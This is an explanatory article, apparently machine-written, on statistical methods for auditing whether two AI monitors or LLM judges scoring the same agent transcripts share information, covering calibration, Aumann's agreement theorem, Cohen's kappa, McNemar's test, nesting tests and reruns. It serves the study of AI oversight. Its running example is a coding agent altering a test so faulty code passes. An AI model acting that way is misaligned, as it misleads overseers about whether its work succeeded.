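# Testing whether two AI graders' judgements on shared cases are consistent with common information

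## What it means for two graders to share information

AI developers often use one AI system to check another. A grader is an AI system that judges cases. The term covers monitors, which read records of an AI agent's work and look for misconduct, and LLM judges, large language models that mark answers. Two graders sometimes disagree about the same case, and the reason matters to people who rely on them. It may be chance variation between runs, which is a nuisance, or a document that reached only one grader, which may call for an investigation. Statistical tests can distinguish some of these causes. Much of the theory behind these tests comes from the study of experts who hold different evidence about one event.

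Suppose a developer gives two monitors the same transcript of a coding agent and asks each for the probability that the agent altered a test so that faulty code would pass. One answers 0.7 and the other 0.5. The transcript is the case. Each number is a score, a grader's stated probability that a defined event is true of the case. A monitor may also give a verdict, which is a decision to flag the transcript or let it pass. Verdicts contain less information than scores, since two monitors that both score 0.7 will give opposite verdicts if one flags at 0.6 and the other at 0.8. The outcome is whether the agent in fact altered the test, which the developer may learn later or never. A full set of outcomes is an answer key.

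Explaining the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 requires a model of how graders arrive at their scores. The usual model is Bayesian. Before seeing a case, a grader assigns the event a probability, called its prior. It then receives a signal, which can be anything that bears on the case, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior, the probability of the event given that signal. An honest grader reports its posterior as its score. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) applies this model to any number of agents with a shared prior *p* about a state that is either high or low. Agent *i* sees signal *s<sub>i</sub>* and arrives at the posterior *x<sub>i</sub>* = P(high | *s<sub>i</sub>*). Two graders have common information when both judge a case from the same inputs. A hidden input bears on the case but reaches only one of them.

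A grader is calibrated if, among the cases it scores *x*, the event is true in a fraction *x* of them. Burdzy and Pitman (2019) write this condition as *X* = P(*A* | *X*) in *Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions*, where *A* is the event and *X* is the expert's stated probability. A calibrated grader's average score therefore equals the fraction of cases in which the event is true.

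### Two signals, each right 70% of the time

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1/2 and there are two signals about it, one in the transcript and one in the agent's private notes. Each signal is correct 70% of the time, and the two are independent given the truth. A grader that sees only the transcript gives the event a probability of 0.7 when the transcript's signal points to it and 0.3 when the signal points away.

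A grader that sees both signals has more evidence. If the event is true, both signals point to it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is false, both still point to it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With a prior of 1/2, the posterior is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. If both signals point away from the event, the posterior is 0.155, and if they conflict, it stays at 0.5. The calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because independent pieces of evidence add up. The prior of 1/2 has log-odds of 0, and each signal adds or subtracts 0.847. Two signals that point to the event give 1.695, which converts back to 0.845.

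| Transcript signal | Notes signal | Share of cases | Score from transcript only | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | for | 29% | 0.7 | 0.845 |
| for | against | 21% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| against | for | 21% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| against | against | 29% | 0.3 | 0.155 |

Both graders are calibrated and average 0.5, but they never return the same score. The monitors that scored 0.7 and 0.5 could be in the table's second row, with each score correct given the information that monitor had.

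### Three claims of decreasing strength

Sharing information can mean three different things for a pair of scores, depending on how much else the graders share.

1. With the same inputs, the same prior and the same reading of the evidence, the two scores are equal on every case.
2. With the same prior and different inputs, the scores may differ, but only some joint distributions of the two scores are possible.
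3. With different priors, only each grader's own average score is constrained, by its own prior.

The claim that two graders will give equal scores requires all three conditions. "Reading of the evidence" means how far a given input moves a grader. A monitor that takes the transcript signal to be right 90% of the time will score 0.9 where another scores 0.7, even with the same page and the same prior. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, call a list of probability estimates coherent if a single probability measure yields all of them, so two unequal estimates of the same event are never coherent. Tests of the claim compare repeated runs, thresholds and rankings on identical inputs, or search for hidden inputs when noise cannot explain a gap between scores. A systematic gap is enough to reject the claim but does not show which condition failed.

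When two graders see different inputs, their scores will often differ, so the evidence is in the pattern of scores over many cases. If one grader sees only the transcript and the other only the notes, one will return 0.7 and the other 0.3 on 42% of cases. Suppose instead that a log shows this split on *every* case, with each grader still averaging 0.5. Each grader's scores look fine alone, but the cases that one scores 0.7 are the same cases that the other scores 0.3, and the event cannot be true in both 70% and 30% of them. Calibrated graders with the same prior could not have produced that log, whatever signals they received. Burdzy and Pitman give the general rule that the pair (*X*, 1 − *X*) is possible only if *X* is always 1/2. Arieli and colleagues call a joint distribution feasible when some set of signals could produce it. Tests of feasibility need paired scores but no answer key.

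When the graders' priors differ, only the constraint on averages remains. A grader's posterior must average out to its prior, and this is the only constraint on a single grader's scores. By the Splitting Lemma, which Arieli and colleagues restate, any distribution of scores with the right average could have come from some signal. A test of this constraint compares one grader's mean score with its declared prior or with a known frequency of the event, so it does not need the other grader's scores.

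The rule that a grader's average score equals its prior concerns the average expected under that prior, which can differ from the average in a real log. Take a grader with prior 0.3 that reads the transcript signal correctly. It scores 0.5 when the signal points to the event and 0.155 when it points away. Under that prior, the signal should point to the event in 42% of cases, which gives an average of 0.3. If the event is in fact true in half the cases, the signal points to it half the time and the log averages 0.328. Apart from sampling error, the log's average matches the prior exactly only when signals occur as often as the prior implies. They do in the example with a shared prior of 1/2 and events true half the time. If two graders' averages over one large pool of cases clearly differ, at least one of them is miscalibrated on that pool.

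### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two reached them from quite different information. This well-known theorem seems to rule out the 0.7 and the 0.5, at least between graders with the same prior.

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann makes this precise with partitions. Let *p* be the shared prior over all possible states of the world. Each person has a partition of the states into cells and learns only which cell contains the true state. Wherever a cell of one person overlaps a cell of the other, the overlap must have positive prior probability. Let *P* be the cell containing the true state in the finest partition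 that is coarser than both. An event is common knowledge at that state if it includes all of *P*. Suppose it is common knowledge that one person's posterior for event *A* is *q*<sub>1</sub> and the other's is *q*<sub>2</sub>. *P* is a disjoint union of the first person's cells, and *A* takes up a fraction *q*<sub>1</sub> of the probability in each, so adding them up gives *p*(*A* ∩ *P*) = *q*<sub>1</sub>*p*(*P*). The same sum over the other person's cells gives *p*(*A* ∩ *P*) = *q*<sub>2</sub>*p*(*P*), so *q*<sub>1</sub> = *q*<sub>2</sub>.

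Two different scores in a log do not contradict this, even if the monitors share a prior, because the condition is not met. The monitors recorded their scores separately, and only the auditor who opens the log knows both. In Aumann's own example, two people have a uniform prior on a coin's bias, and each sees one private toss. The one who sees heads assigns a probability of 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails assigns 1/3. A log written at that point would show a wide gap, even though both people reasoned correctly. When they tell each other their probabilities, both move to 1/2.

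Two graders can know each other's scores and still differ without either making a mistake. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, which carries over to four equally common kinds of transcript, α, β, γ and δ, with the event true of α and δ. The first grader can tell only whether a transcript belongs to {α, β} or to {γ, δ}, and the second can tell only whether it is δ. On a transcript of kind α, the first gives 1/2 and the second gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's score, because the first gives 1/2 on every transcript and the second gives 1/3 on both α and β. But the second grader cannot rule out γ, and on γ the first could not rule out δ, where the second would give 1. The second grader therefore cannot be sure that the first knows its score, so the scores are not common knowledge.

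So the theorem applies directly to graders that exchange scores until the scores stop changing, and only indirectly to a log of separate judgements. Arieli and colleagues make the indirect connection with a quantitative version of the theorem, in which scores must be approximately equal when they are approximately common knowledge. For two graders, this version is equivalent to feasibility.

### Whether the scores are probabilities of one event

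Everything so far assumes that both numbers are probabilities of the same event. It is easy to compare probabilities of different events by mistake, because many LLM judges return a verdict together with their confidence that it is right. If one monitor flags a transcript with confidence 0.8 and another passes it with confidence 0.8, the auditor has to convert the second monitor's number to a 0.2 probability of misconduct before comparing them. Quality marks can't be converted to probabilities this way. In an experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 marked answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so it often gave equal marks to answers it could tell apart when asked to compare them directly.

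The source of a grader's confidence also matters. It can come from the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens, from a figure it states in words, or from behavioural cues, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model may be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B on 490 pairs. A won 76% of the time where the judge's stated probability averaged 0.88, and 46% where it averaged 0.69. Token probabilities were worse calibrated, averaging 0.98 in the top bin against an observed rate of 61%. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) likewise found that self-reported confidence was the best calibrated of the methods it tried, though the values bunched towards the top of the scale. On this evidence, an auditor should ask for an explicit probability.

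Even the best of those tried can be poorly calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups judgements into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and the share of its judgements that were correct, weighted by bin size. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of hard answer pairs with one correct answer in each. The error ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18 and GPT-4o at 39. Most of the error was overconfidence.

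A judge's calibration can differ greatly between sets of cases. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, report a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge with a calibration error of 0.263 on JudgeBench and 0.007 on the easier RewardBench. Their explanation is that a judge that nearly always claims to be sure will look calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. They also trained linear probes, simple regressions that read a confidence off the judge's internal activations. The probes had much lower error on most of the harder sets but were too cautious on RewardBench, where they raised the same judge's error from 0.007 to 0.190. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, conclude more generally that calibration is a property of a judge on a particular distribution of cases. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a calibration result from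 a public benchmark holds for a store of agent transcripts.

Afrin and Shihab's judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, which is the kind of score needed here. Such probabilities can be graded by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a judge that always gives 0.5 gets 0.25. Eight small open models averaged 0.414 and four somewhat larger ones 0.299, so both groups would have done better by giving 0.5 every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0.232, on 320 answers. For newer models, most of the evidence is about how well they forecast their own performance, which is a related skill. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a Brier score of 0.103, while five of the 15 did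 worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) put 100 open conjectures to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Its mean estimate of its chance of resolving a conjecture was 0.617, and it resolved about a tenth of them, though its estimates still ranked the conjectures better than chance.

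An auditor without outcomes could mistake a grader's overconfidence for a hidden input. If a grader sees only the transcript signal and doubles its log-odds, it scores 0.845 or 0.155, the same values that an honest grader reaches after two agreeing signals. Outcomes would reveal the overconfidence, because the event is true in only 70% of the cases scored 0.845. Overconfidence affects tests of equal scores least, because two graders that distort the same posterior in the same way still return equal numbers. Feasibility tests and tests of averages depend directly on calibration. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has zero calibration error, but its stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its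 wrong ones.

Knowing some outcomes from the cases at hand helps recalibration a good deal. Afrin and Shihab divided each judge's log-odds by a constant fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new domain, and the average calibration error of the eight small judges fell from 0.393 to 0.254, which is still large. Without any outcomes, recalibration has no guarantee of accuracy. Suppose every new case looks the same and gets the same score, and the event is true in either a quarter or three quarters of them. The auditor cannot tell which, so any recalibrated probability will be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two situations. Recalibration can also destroy evidence. Platt scaling rescales the log-odds and adds a constant to them, and a difference in priors is a constant shift in log-odds, so an auditor who fits Platt scaling to each grader separately will tend to erase a difference in priors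 before testing for it.

### Whether training is a prior or an input

Two models from different developers have been trained on different data. One may have learned from thousands of repositories similar to the one in the transcript, and the other from few. The mathematics does not determine whether that learning is part of the prior or an input that only one grader received.

Aumann discusses a position, which he takes from the economist John Harsanyi, that would settle what counts as shared information. It holds that subjective probabilities should differ only because information differs, so people who had always received precisely the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Applied to graders, this makes all training a kind of signal on top of one original prior. Two copies of one model would then share everything, and any two different models would have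 hidden inputs by definition. If two different models scored one transcript differently, the auditor would reject common information, but the same would happen with practically every pair of models on the market, and the auditor would learn nothing about what either grader received along with the case.

A second problem with counting training as an input is that each grader is trained once, while a log holds many cases. Suppose training left one grader expecting misconduct in 30% of transcripts and the other in 50%. On Harsanyi's view they shared a prior before training, so their scores should be feasible, but only over all the trainings they might have had. The log reflects only one training for each grader. Their average scores will therefore differ across the whole log, and a feasibility test can reject them even though both graders saw the same information in every case.

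Counting training as part of the prior avoids both problems and fits the definition of a prior as what a grader assigns before it sees the particular case. What training taught a grader about weighing evidence then counts as part of how it reads the evidence. Rejecting equal scores on identical transcripts means that the graders differ in their priors or in how they read the evidence, and does not rule out common information. Rejecting feasibility means that the graders are not calibrated to one prior, which may result from their training rather than from a leak.

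Memorised cases fit this convention badly. If one grader's training data included the transcripts under test, or their answer key, its extra knowledge changes from case to case as a signal does, so an auditor looking for contamination should count that knowledge as a hidden input.

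## Separating noise, thresholds and rankings when inputs are identical

Two monitors that read the same transcripts can disagree about which ones to flag for several reasons, which a single agreement figure cannot separate. A monitor may flag a borderline transcript on one run and pass it on the next. Two monitors may rank the transcripts identically, from least to most suspicious, but start flagging at different points in the ranking. Or they may rank the transcripts differently because they weigh the evidence differently.

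### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a standard agreement figure for two graders. It corrects for the agreement they would reach if each flagged cases at its own rate but without regard to the other's verdicts. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the verdicts match, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share that the two flag rates alone would produce, then

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

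Kappa is 1 when the verdicts always match and 0 when they match no more often than the flag rates imply.

Two example logs each contain 1,000 cases. In each log, graders A and B both flag 80 cases, both pass 840 and disagree on the remaining 80. In the one-way log, B alone flags all 80 of the disputed cases. In the two-way log, A alone flags 40 of them and B alone flags the other 40.

| | One-way log | Two-way log |
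|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 80 | 80 |
| Only A flags | 0 | 40 |
| Only B flags | 80 | 40 |
| Neither flags | 840 | 840 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Agreement from flag rates alone | 0.786 | 0.789 |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| McNemar's statistic | 80 | 0 |

In the one-way log, A flags 8% of cases and B flags 16%, so *p<sub>e</sub>* = 0.08 × 0.16 + 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.786. In the two-way log, both flag 12%, and the same formula gives 0.789. Although the kappas are almost equal, the logs need different explanations. One ranking with two thresholds fits the one-way log perfectly, but it can produce the two-way log only if the graders' verdicts vary from run to run.

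Kappa also depends on how common flags are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, each grader flags 40 that the other does not, so they disagree on 80. Kappa is 0.84 if they both flag another 460 cases, but 0.16 if they both flag only another 10. A low kappa on a log with little misconduct may therefore reflect only that misconduct is rare.

Other coefficients have the same problem. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) score simulated coding-agent sessions from 1 to 10, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several graders and ordered scores. Alpha was between 0.63 and 0.75 for scores of the agents' behaviour and at most 0.15 for scores of how realistic the scenario was. Alpha tends to be low when scores vary little, and Slater and colleagues attribute the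 low figure to the narrow band in which most realism scores fell.

So kappa is not a test of common information. It can be low when graders have identical inputs but different thresholds, and high when their inputs differ but usually favour the same verdict. A high kappa also doesn't mean that the verdicts are accurate, since both graders can make the same mistakes.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant cases. If *a* is the number of cases that only A flags and *b* the number that only B flags, the difference between the two flag rates is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, so the cases on which the graders agree cancel out. If both graders tend to flag equally often, each discordant case is equally likely to fall on either side. The test statistic is

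χ² = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*),

and a value above 3.84 rejects equal flag rates at the 5% level. With few discordant cases, an auditor should use the exact binomial probability of the split. The statistic is 80 for the one-way log and 0 for the two-way log.

Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent samples ignores the fact that both graders judged the same cases. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, both graders flag 80, A alone flags 30 and B alone flags 50, so A flags 11% and B flags 13%. A test for two independent samples gives a p-value of 0.17. McNemar's test gives 0.025 on the same data because it leaves out the variation between cases that affects both graders alike.

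Many monitors use several categories, such as pass, review and flag. The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to this case by checking whether the two graders use each category equally often. Bowker's test checks every pair of categories for symmetry. If *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of cases that A puts in category *i* and B in category *j*, the test statistic is the sum of (*n<sub>ij</sub>* − *n<sub>ji</sub>*)²/(*n<sub>ij</sub>* + *n<sub>ji</sub>*) over all pairs of categories. With *k* categories, it has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 degrees of freedom.

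The Stuart–Maxwell and Bowker tests can give opposite answers. Suppose A passes 30 cases that B sends to review, flags 30 that B passes, and sends 30 to review that B flags, and the graders agree on everything else. A then uses each category as often as B does, so the Stuart–Maxwell statistic is 0. Bowker's statistic is 90 on three degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence of asymmetry.

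With two categories, McNemar's test misses any disagreement that runs equally in both directions, however large. For example, *Judicial Errors* (Norris, 2017) estimates from Canadian refugee appeals that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree on the correct decision for 13% of them, which the test would not detect.

When the test rejects, verdicts alone cannot show whether the graders have different thresholds or different priors. A grader flags a case when its prior log-odds plus the evidence exceed its threshold, so raising the prior log-odds by a fixed amount has the same effect on its verdicts as lowering the threshold by that amount.

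### The nesting test

When A and B share a ranking, the set of cases that one flags is nested inside the set that the other flags. Let *r*(*x*) be the position of case *x* in the ranking, with more suspicious cases higher. A flags *x* when *r*(*x*) > *t<sub>A</sub>*, and B flags it when *r*(*x*) > *t<sub>B</sub>*. If B has the lower threshold, every case that A flags satisfies *r*(*x*) > *t<sub>A</sub>* ≥ *t<sub>B</sub>*, so B flags it too.

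The converse also holds. If the set that B flags contains the set that A flags, a single ranking can account for both, with the cases that A flags at the top, then those that only B flags, then the rest. With more graders, a single ranking can account for all of them only if the flagged sets form a chain, each inside the next. With ordered categories such as pass, review and flag, the graders' sets of cases above each cut-off must be nested, though the stricter grader at one cut-off may be the more lenient at another.

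To apply the test, an auditor counts the cases in the smaller of the two discordant groups. The count is 0 in the one-way log and 40 in the two-way log. If each grader always gave the same verdict on the same case, a single case in the smaller group would rule out a shared ranking. Real graders vary, so the auditor also needs to know how many such cases noise would produce.

Finding no cases that only A flags is stronger evidence of a shared ranking in some logs than in others. At the flag rates in the one-way log, two unrelated graders would produce about 67 such cases, so finding none strongly favours a shared ranking. But if A flags 1% of cases and B flags half, only 1% of the disagreements between two unrelated graders would be cases that only A flags, so the flagged sets would look almost nested whatever the rankings were.

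Scores allow a more demanding test. If A and B share one ranking, nesting must hold at every pair of thresholds, so they cannot put any two cases in opposite orders. An auditor can also compare the 100 cases that each grader scores highest. If the graders share a ranking without ties, the two lists are identical, whatever the thresholds. Ties weaken both tests, and they are common when a judge uses only about 20 distinct marks, as Landesberg found GPT-5 did.

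Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, made a similar comparison among human experts who scored about 300 product ideas. Average scores differed considerably between experts, and Krippendorff's alpha on the exact scores was often close to zero. To remove differences in strictness, the researchers then took the ideas each expert scored above that expert's own median and compared these sets between experts. Agreement, measured as the number of ideas in both sets divided by the number in either, was higher in many settings. Some of this increase comes from the measure, because two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would have an overlap of about 0.33, whereas chance agreement gives an alpha of 0.

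Nesting can also hold when one grader has a hidden input. In the earlier example of two independent signals, each right 70% of the time, suppose one grader reads only the transcript, the other also reads the agent's notes, and both flag at 0.6. The transcript-only grader flags the 50% of cases in which the transcript points to misconduct. The better-informed grader flags only the 29% in which both signals do, and the transcript-only grader flags all of these too. If one grader read only the transcript and the other only the notes, each would flag 21% of cases that the other did not, and nesting would fail. So graders whose flags are not nested cannot share a ranking, but nested flags do not establish common information. The test also needs both graders' verdicts on the whole pool, because if one grader sees only the cases the other has flagged, its flags will always be nested.

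### Violations among human judges

Economists use the term "monotonicity" for nesting, and much research on courts depends on it. As Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) describe in *Leniency Designs*, courts and agencies often assign cases to decision-makers more or less at random, so researchers can estimate the effect of a decision, such as detention before trial, by comparing people who drew lenient decision-makers with people who drew strict ones. *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024) states the usual assumption that if one judge detains more often than another, the stricter judge detains everyone the more lenient one detains.

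In most of this research, only one judge decides each defendant's case, so researchers cannot see where judges would disagree. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026), instead used panels on which several judges vote on the same case. For each pair of judges, he identified which one was more often the stricter when they disagreed, then counted the disagreements in which the other was stricter.

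| Court | Judges per panel | Split cases | Share of split cases that break nesting | Share of pairwise disagreements that break nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo Appeal Court | 5 | 1,306 | 35% | 16% |
| Brazilian Superior Court | 5 | 76 | 49% | 20% |
| US Supreme Court | 9 | 1,516 | 42% | 10% |

The shares of cases are high partly because a single pair of judges can break nesting, and a panel of nine contains 36 pairs. For a log from two graders, the pairwise shares are the right comparison. These shares cannot exceed 50%, because the judge who is usually stricter is by definition stricter in at least half of the pair's disagreements. The two-way log reaches that maximum. The three courts in the table decide only questions of law, but Sigstad found similar pairwise rates where judges also decide facts: 15% in São Paulo criminal trials before panels and 11% in Norwegian criminal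 appeals.

Violations were much rarer between the most lenient and strictest judges on a panel. The most lenient judge was the stricter of the two in 4.3% of São Paulo cases, 2.6% of Brazilian Superior Court cases and 1.1% of US Supreme Court cases. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a large gap in flag rates limits how often violations can occur. An auditor therefore learns most about rankings from graders that flag at similar rates.

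When two graders have similar rates, it can be hard to decide which is stricter. Sigstad's example is two São Paulo judges, Coelho and Castro, who decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of them and Castro in 3%, or about 8 cases and 2. McNemar's statistic for that split is 3.6, just short of the 5% cut-off. Using the same cases to pick the stricter judge and to count violations tends to understate violations, because the smaller number always becomes the violation count. Picking the stricter judge from all the other cases tends to overstate them, and when Sigstad did this, the shares of split cases rose to 36%, 55% and 43%. The choice made little difference in his data, but it could matter more when there are few discordant cases, so an auditor should report both figures.

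Sigstad also showed that standard tests can miss violations of nesting when verdicts on the same case can't be matched. He deleted the case identifiers and ran the tests as if each vote came from a separate, randomly assigned case. One test checks whether judges who are strict overall are also strict within each type of crime. Another, from Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, also uses case outcomes, which Sigstad simulated so that violations would do the most damage. When applied panel by panel, none of the tests rejected nesting after he corrected for multiple comparisons, even though more than a third of the cases violated it. A version of the test by Frandsen and colleagues that pools all panels did reject nesting, but it can do so even when nesting holds.

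These violation rates do not show how much of the disagreement comes from rankings. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) suggests that a judge who is tough on drug offences may be lenient toward white-collar crime, which would be a stable difference in ranking. But when Sigstad sorted cases by broad type of crime and by whether the prosecutor had appealed, the disagreements visible at that level broke nesting only 3.9% of the time, which is a lower bound. Finer differences between cases could explain the remaining violations. So could day-to-day variation in a single judge, which is undetectable when a panel votes only once on each case.

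Panel members also influence each other. Pairs of São Paulo judges on the same panel disagreed in 0.6% of cases. Based on how each judge voted when voting first, they would have disagreed in at least 7% if they had decided separately. Monitors that can read each other's verdicts might converge in the same way, so an auditor should run them separately.

The violations matter little for research on courts. Judges who vote for the tougher result in a case are still stricter on average than those who do not, and BI Norwegian Business School reports that the resulting bias in estimates is remarkably small. This gives an auditor little reassurance, because two graders can share a ranking on average and still disagree about the particular transcript under investigation.

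### Running each grader twice

Noise alone can produce the two-way log. Suppose 160 of the 1,000 transcripts are borderline, and each grader independently flags each of them with probability 1/2 on every run. Both graders always flag 40 other transcripts and always pass the remaining 800. On one run, both should flag the 40 clear cases and about 40 borderline ones, A alone should flag about 40, B alone should flag about 40, and both should pass about 840. The graders have the same probability of flagging each transcript, but only a second run can reveal this.

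Let *p* be the probability that A flags a given case on one run, and *q* the probability that B does. Two independent runs of A disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of B with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A run of A disagrees with a run of B with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The between-grader rate exceeds the average of the two within-grader rates by (*p* − *q*)². Averaged over all cases, this excess is zero only if *p* = *q* for every case.

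With two runs per grader, each case has four verdicts. The most useful cases have exactly two flags. The table gives the expected results under three explanations, and its last three columns count only these two-flag cases.

| Explanation | A-with-B disagreement | A-with-A and B-with-B | Both flags from A | Both flags from B | One flag from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds, no noise (one-way log) | 8% | 0% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
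| Different rankings, no noise (two-way log) | 8% | 0% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Noise only (two-way log) | 8% | 8% | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If the graders behave identically, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and the two flags are equally likely to fall on any pair of the four runs. Two of the six possible pairs come from the same grader, so noise alone should put both flags with one grader in a third of the two-flag cases, or 20 of the 60 in the table. With stable graders that differ in threshold or ranking, both flags come from one grader in all 80. In a log with 60 two-flag cases, about 27 would need to have both flags from one grader to reject identical behaviour at the 5% level.

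The same idea works for scores. The auditor measures the gap between the graders, such as the A-with-B difference minus the average within-grader difference. The auditor then shuffles the labels among the four runs within each case, so that differences between easy and hard cases don't enter the comparison, recomputes the gap, and repeats this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one. With only one run per grader, shuffling can test only for an overall difference in flag rates, and for two graders it becomes the exact form of McNemar's test.

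If noise cannot explain the gap, the direction of the gap helps to identify the cause. If B gave both flags in almost all the surplus two-flag cases, a lower threshold or a higher prior in B is enough to explain the surplus. Surpluses on both sides suggest that the graders rank the cases differently, but they can also arise if one grader is noisier. For example, if B always follows the shared ranking, while A sometimes misses a strong case and sometimes flags a weak one, A will flag strong cases less often than B and weak cases more often. To distinguish this from a different ranking, the auditor needs more than two runs, enough to order the cases by how often each grader flags them.

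The runs must also be real repetitions. Reusing a stored answer adds no information. A model set to give its most probable answer may give the same one every time, even if that answer depends on an arbitrary detail, such as which of two answers comes first in the prompt. It is better to vary such details, in the same way for both graders. Commercial models can change during a study, so the auditor should alternate between runs of A and B.

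### Mistakes with reruns and related cases

Rerunning only the cases on which the graders disagreed saves money, but it makes disagreement appear to fall because of regression to the mean. In the noise-only example, the graders disagreed on 80 borderline cases. If the auditor reruns those cases, each grader again flags each one with probability 1/2, so they disagree on only about 40. The drop occurs because the auditor selected cases in which chance had pushed the verdicts apart, and the new verdicts are independent of the old ones. Rerunning the 80 borderline cases on which the graders happened to agree would produce about 40 new disagreements, bringing the total back to about 80.

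Selective reruns also distort the estimate of noise. Grader A disagrees with its own first verdict on half of the selected cases, but on only 8% of cases in the whole log. If a full rerun costs too much, the auditor can rerun all the discordant cases and a random tenth of the others, counting each case in that tenth ten times. The comparison should then use two new runs from each grader and leave out the run used to select the cases.

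Counting repeated runs as extra cases is another mistake. Suppose two graders disagree on eight cases, three that only A flags and five that only B flags. McNemar's statistic is 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference. If both graders give the same verdicts on ten runs and the auditor counts every run as a new case, the split becomes 30 to 50 and the statistic rises to 5.0. The auditor has learned that the graders are stable on those eight cases, but nothing more about which grader flags more often in general.

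Different cases can also be related. Twenty transcripts of one coding task may contain the same ambiguous instruction, and two graders will then differ twenty times for one reason. Kassis (2026), in *мімео*, deals with this by treating each task as a single unit. He tested whether adding background material to a prompt made it harder for LLM judges to recognise which expert an AI agent was imitating. Recognition fell by 18 to 23 percentage points. He compared this fall with the results he would get by reversing the signs of the task differences in every possible combination. Six tasks give only 64 combinations, so his p-value of 0.031 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can produce, however many answers the judges mark. An auditor with transcripts from only a few tasks faces much the same limit.

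### Measurements on LLM graders

A judge that must pick the better of two answers cannot be strict or lenient, so comparing answers removes the threshold. Disagreement between such judges must come from noise, a habit such as favouring the first answer, or different rankings. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected such choices from 21 LLM judges on 50,013 pairs of responses. On average, two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time.

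Cao and colleagues also had each judge compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and fitted weights that predict the judge's overall choices from these comparisons. Weights fitted to separate halves of the same judge's data were very similar, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986. The weights of different judges had an average correlation of only 0.609. Pure noise would not give each judge its own reproducible weights, so a good part of the disagreement must be stable.

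Despite this result, an auditor still has to measure how often judge A disagrees with itself on repeated runs of the cases in question. Weights describe a judge's tendencies over thousands of pairs, and a judge with very stable weights may still pick different winners for a close pair on different runs. Cao and colleagues found that even when two judges agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Different weights or run-to-run variation could explain this.

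The attribute comparisons show where the judges' readings diverge. Among 19 judges, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This figure counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer with the responses in either order, which probably raises it. Cao and colleagues also left out two judges whose attribute comparisons depended heavily on the order, and including them lowers the figure to 83.6%. Agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. Two monitors deciding whether an agent's claims are true may therefore differ in how they read the transcript, as well as in how much weight they give to what they find.

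Four judges compared 112 pairs of answers and voted for the one that sounded more like a named expert. The share of votes for answers based on a sourced profile of the expert ranged from 37% to 51% across judges. In a label-permutation test, Kassis shuffled the judges' labels within each pair and very rarely got a spread as large as the real one (*p* = 0.00095), so chance alone is a poor explanation. The same judges differed much less when they used an answer key to mark 20 factual answers from an agent with a keyword search tool, with totals ranging from 15 to 17 correct. Twenty questions is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that defining the event precisely will remove some disagreements before any testing begins.

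## Telling different priors from different readings of the evidence

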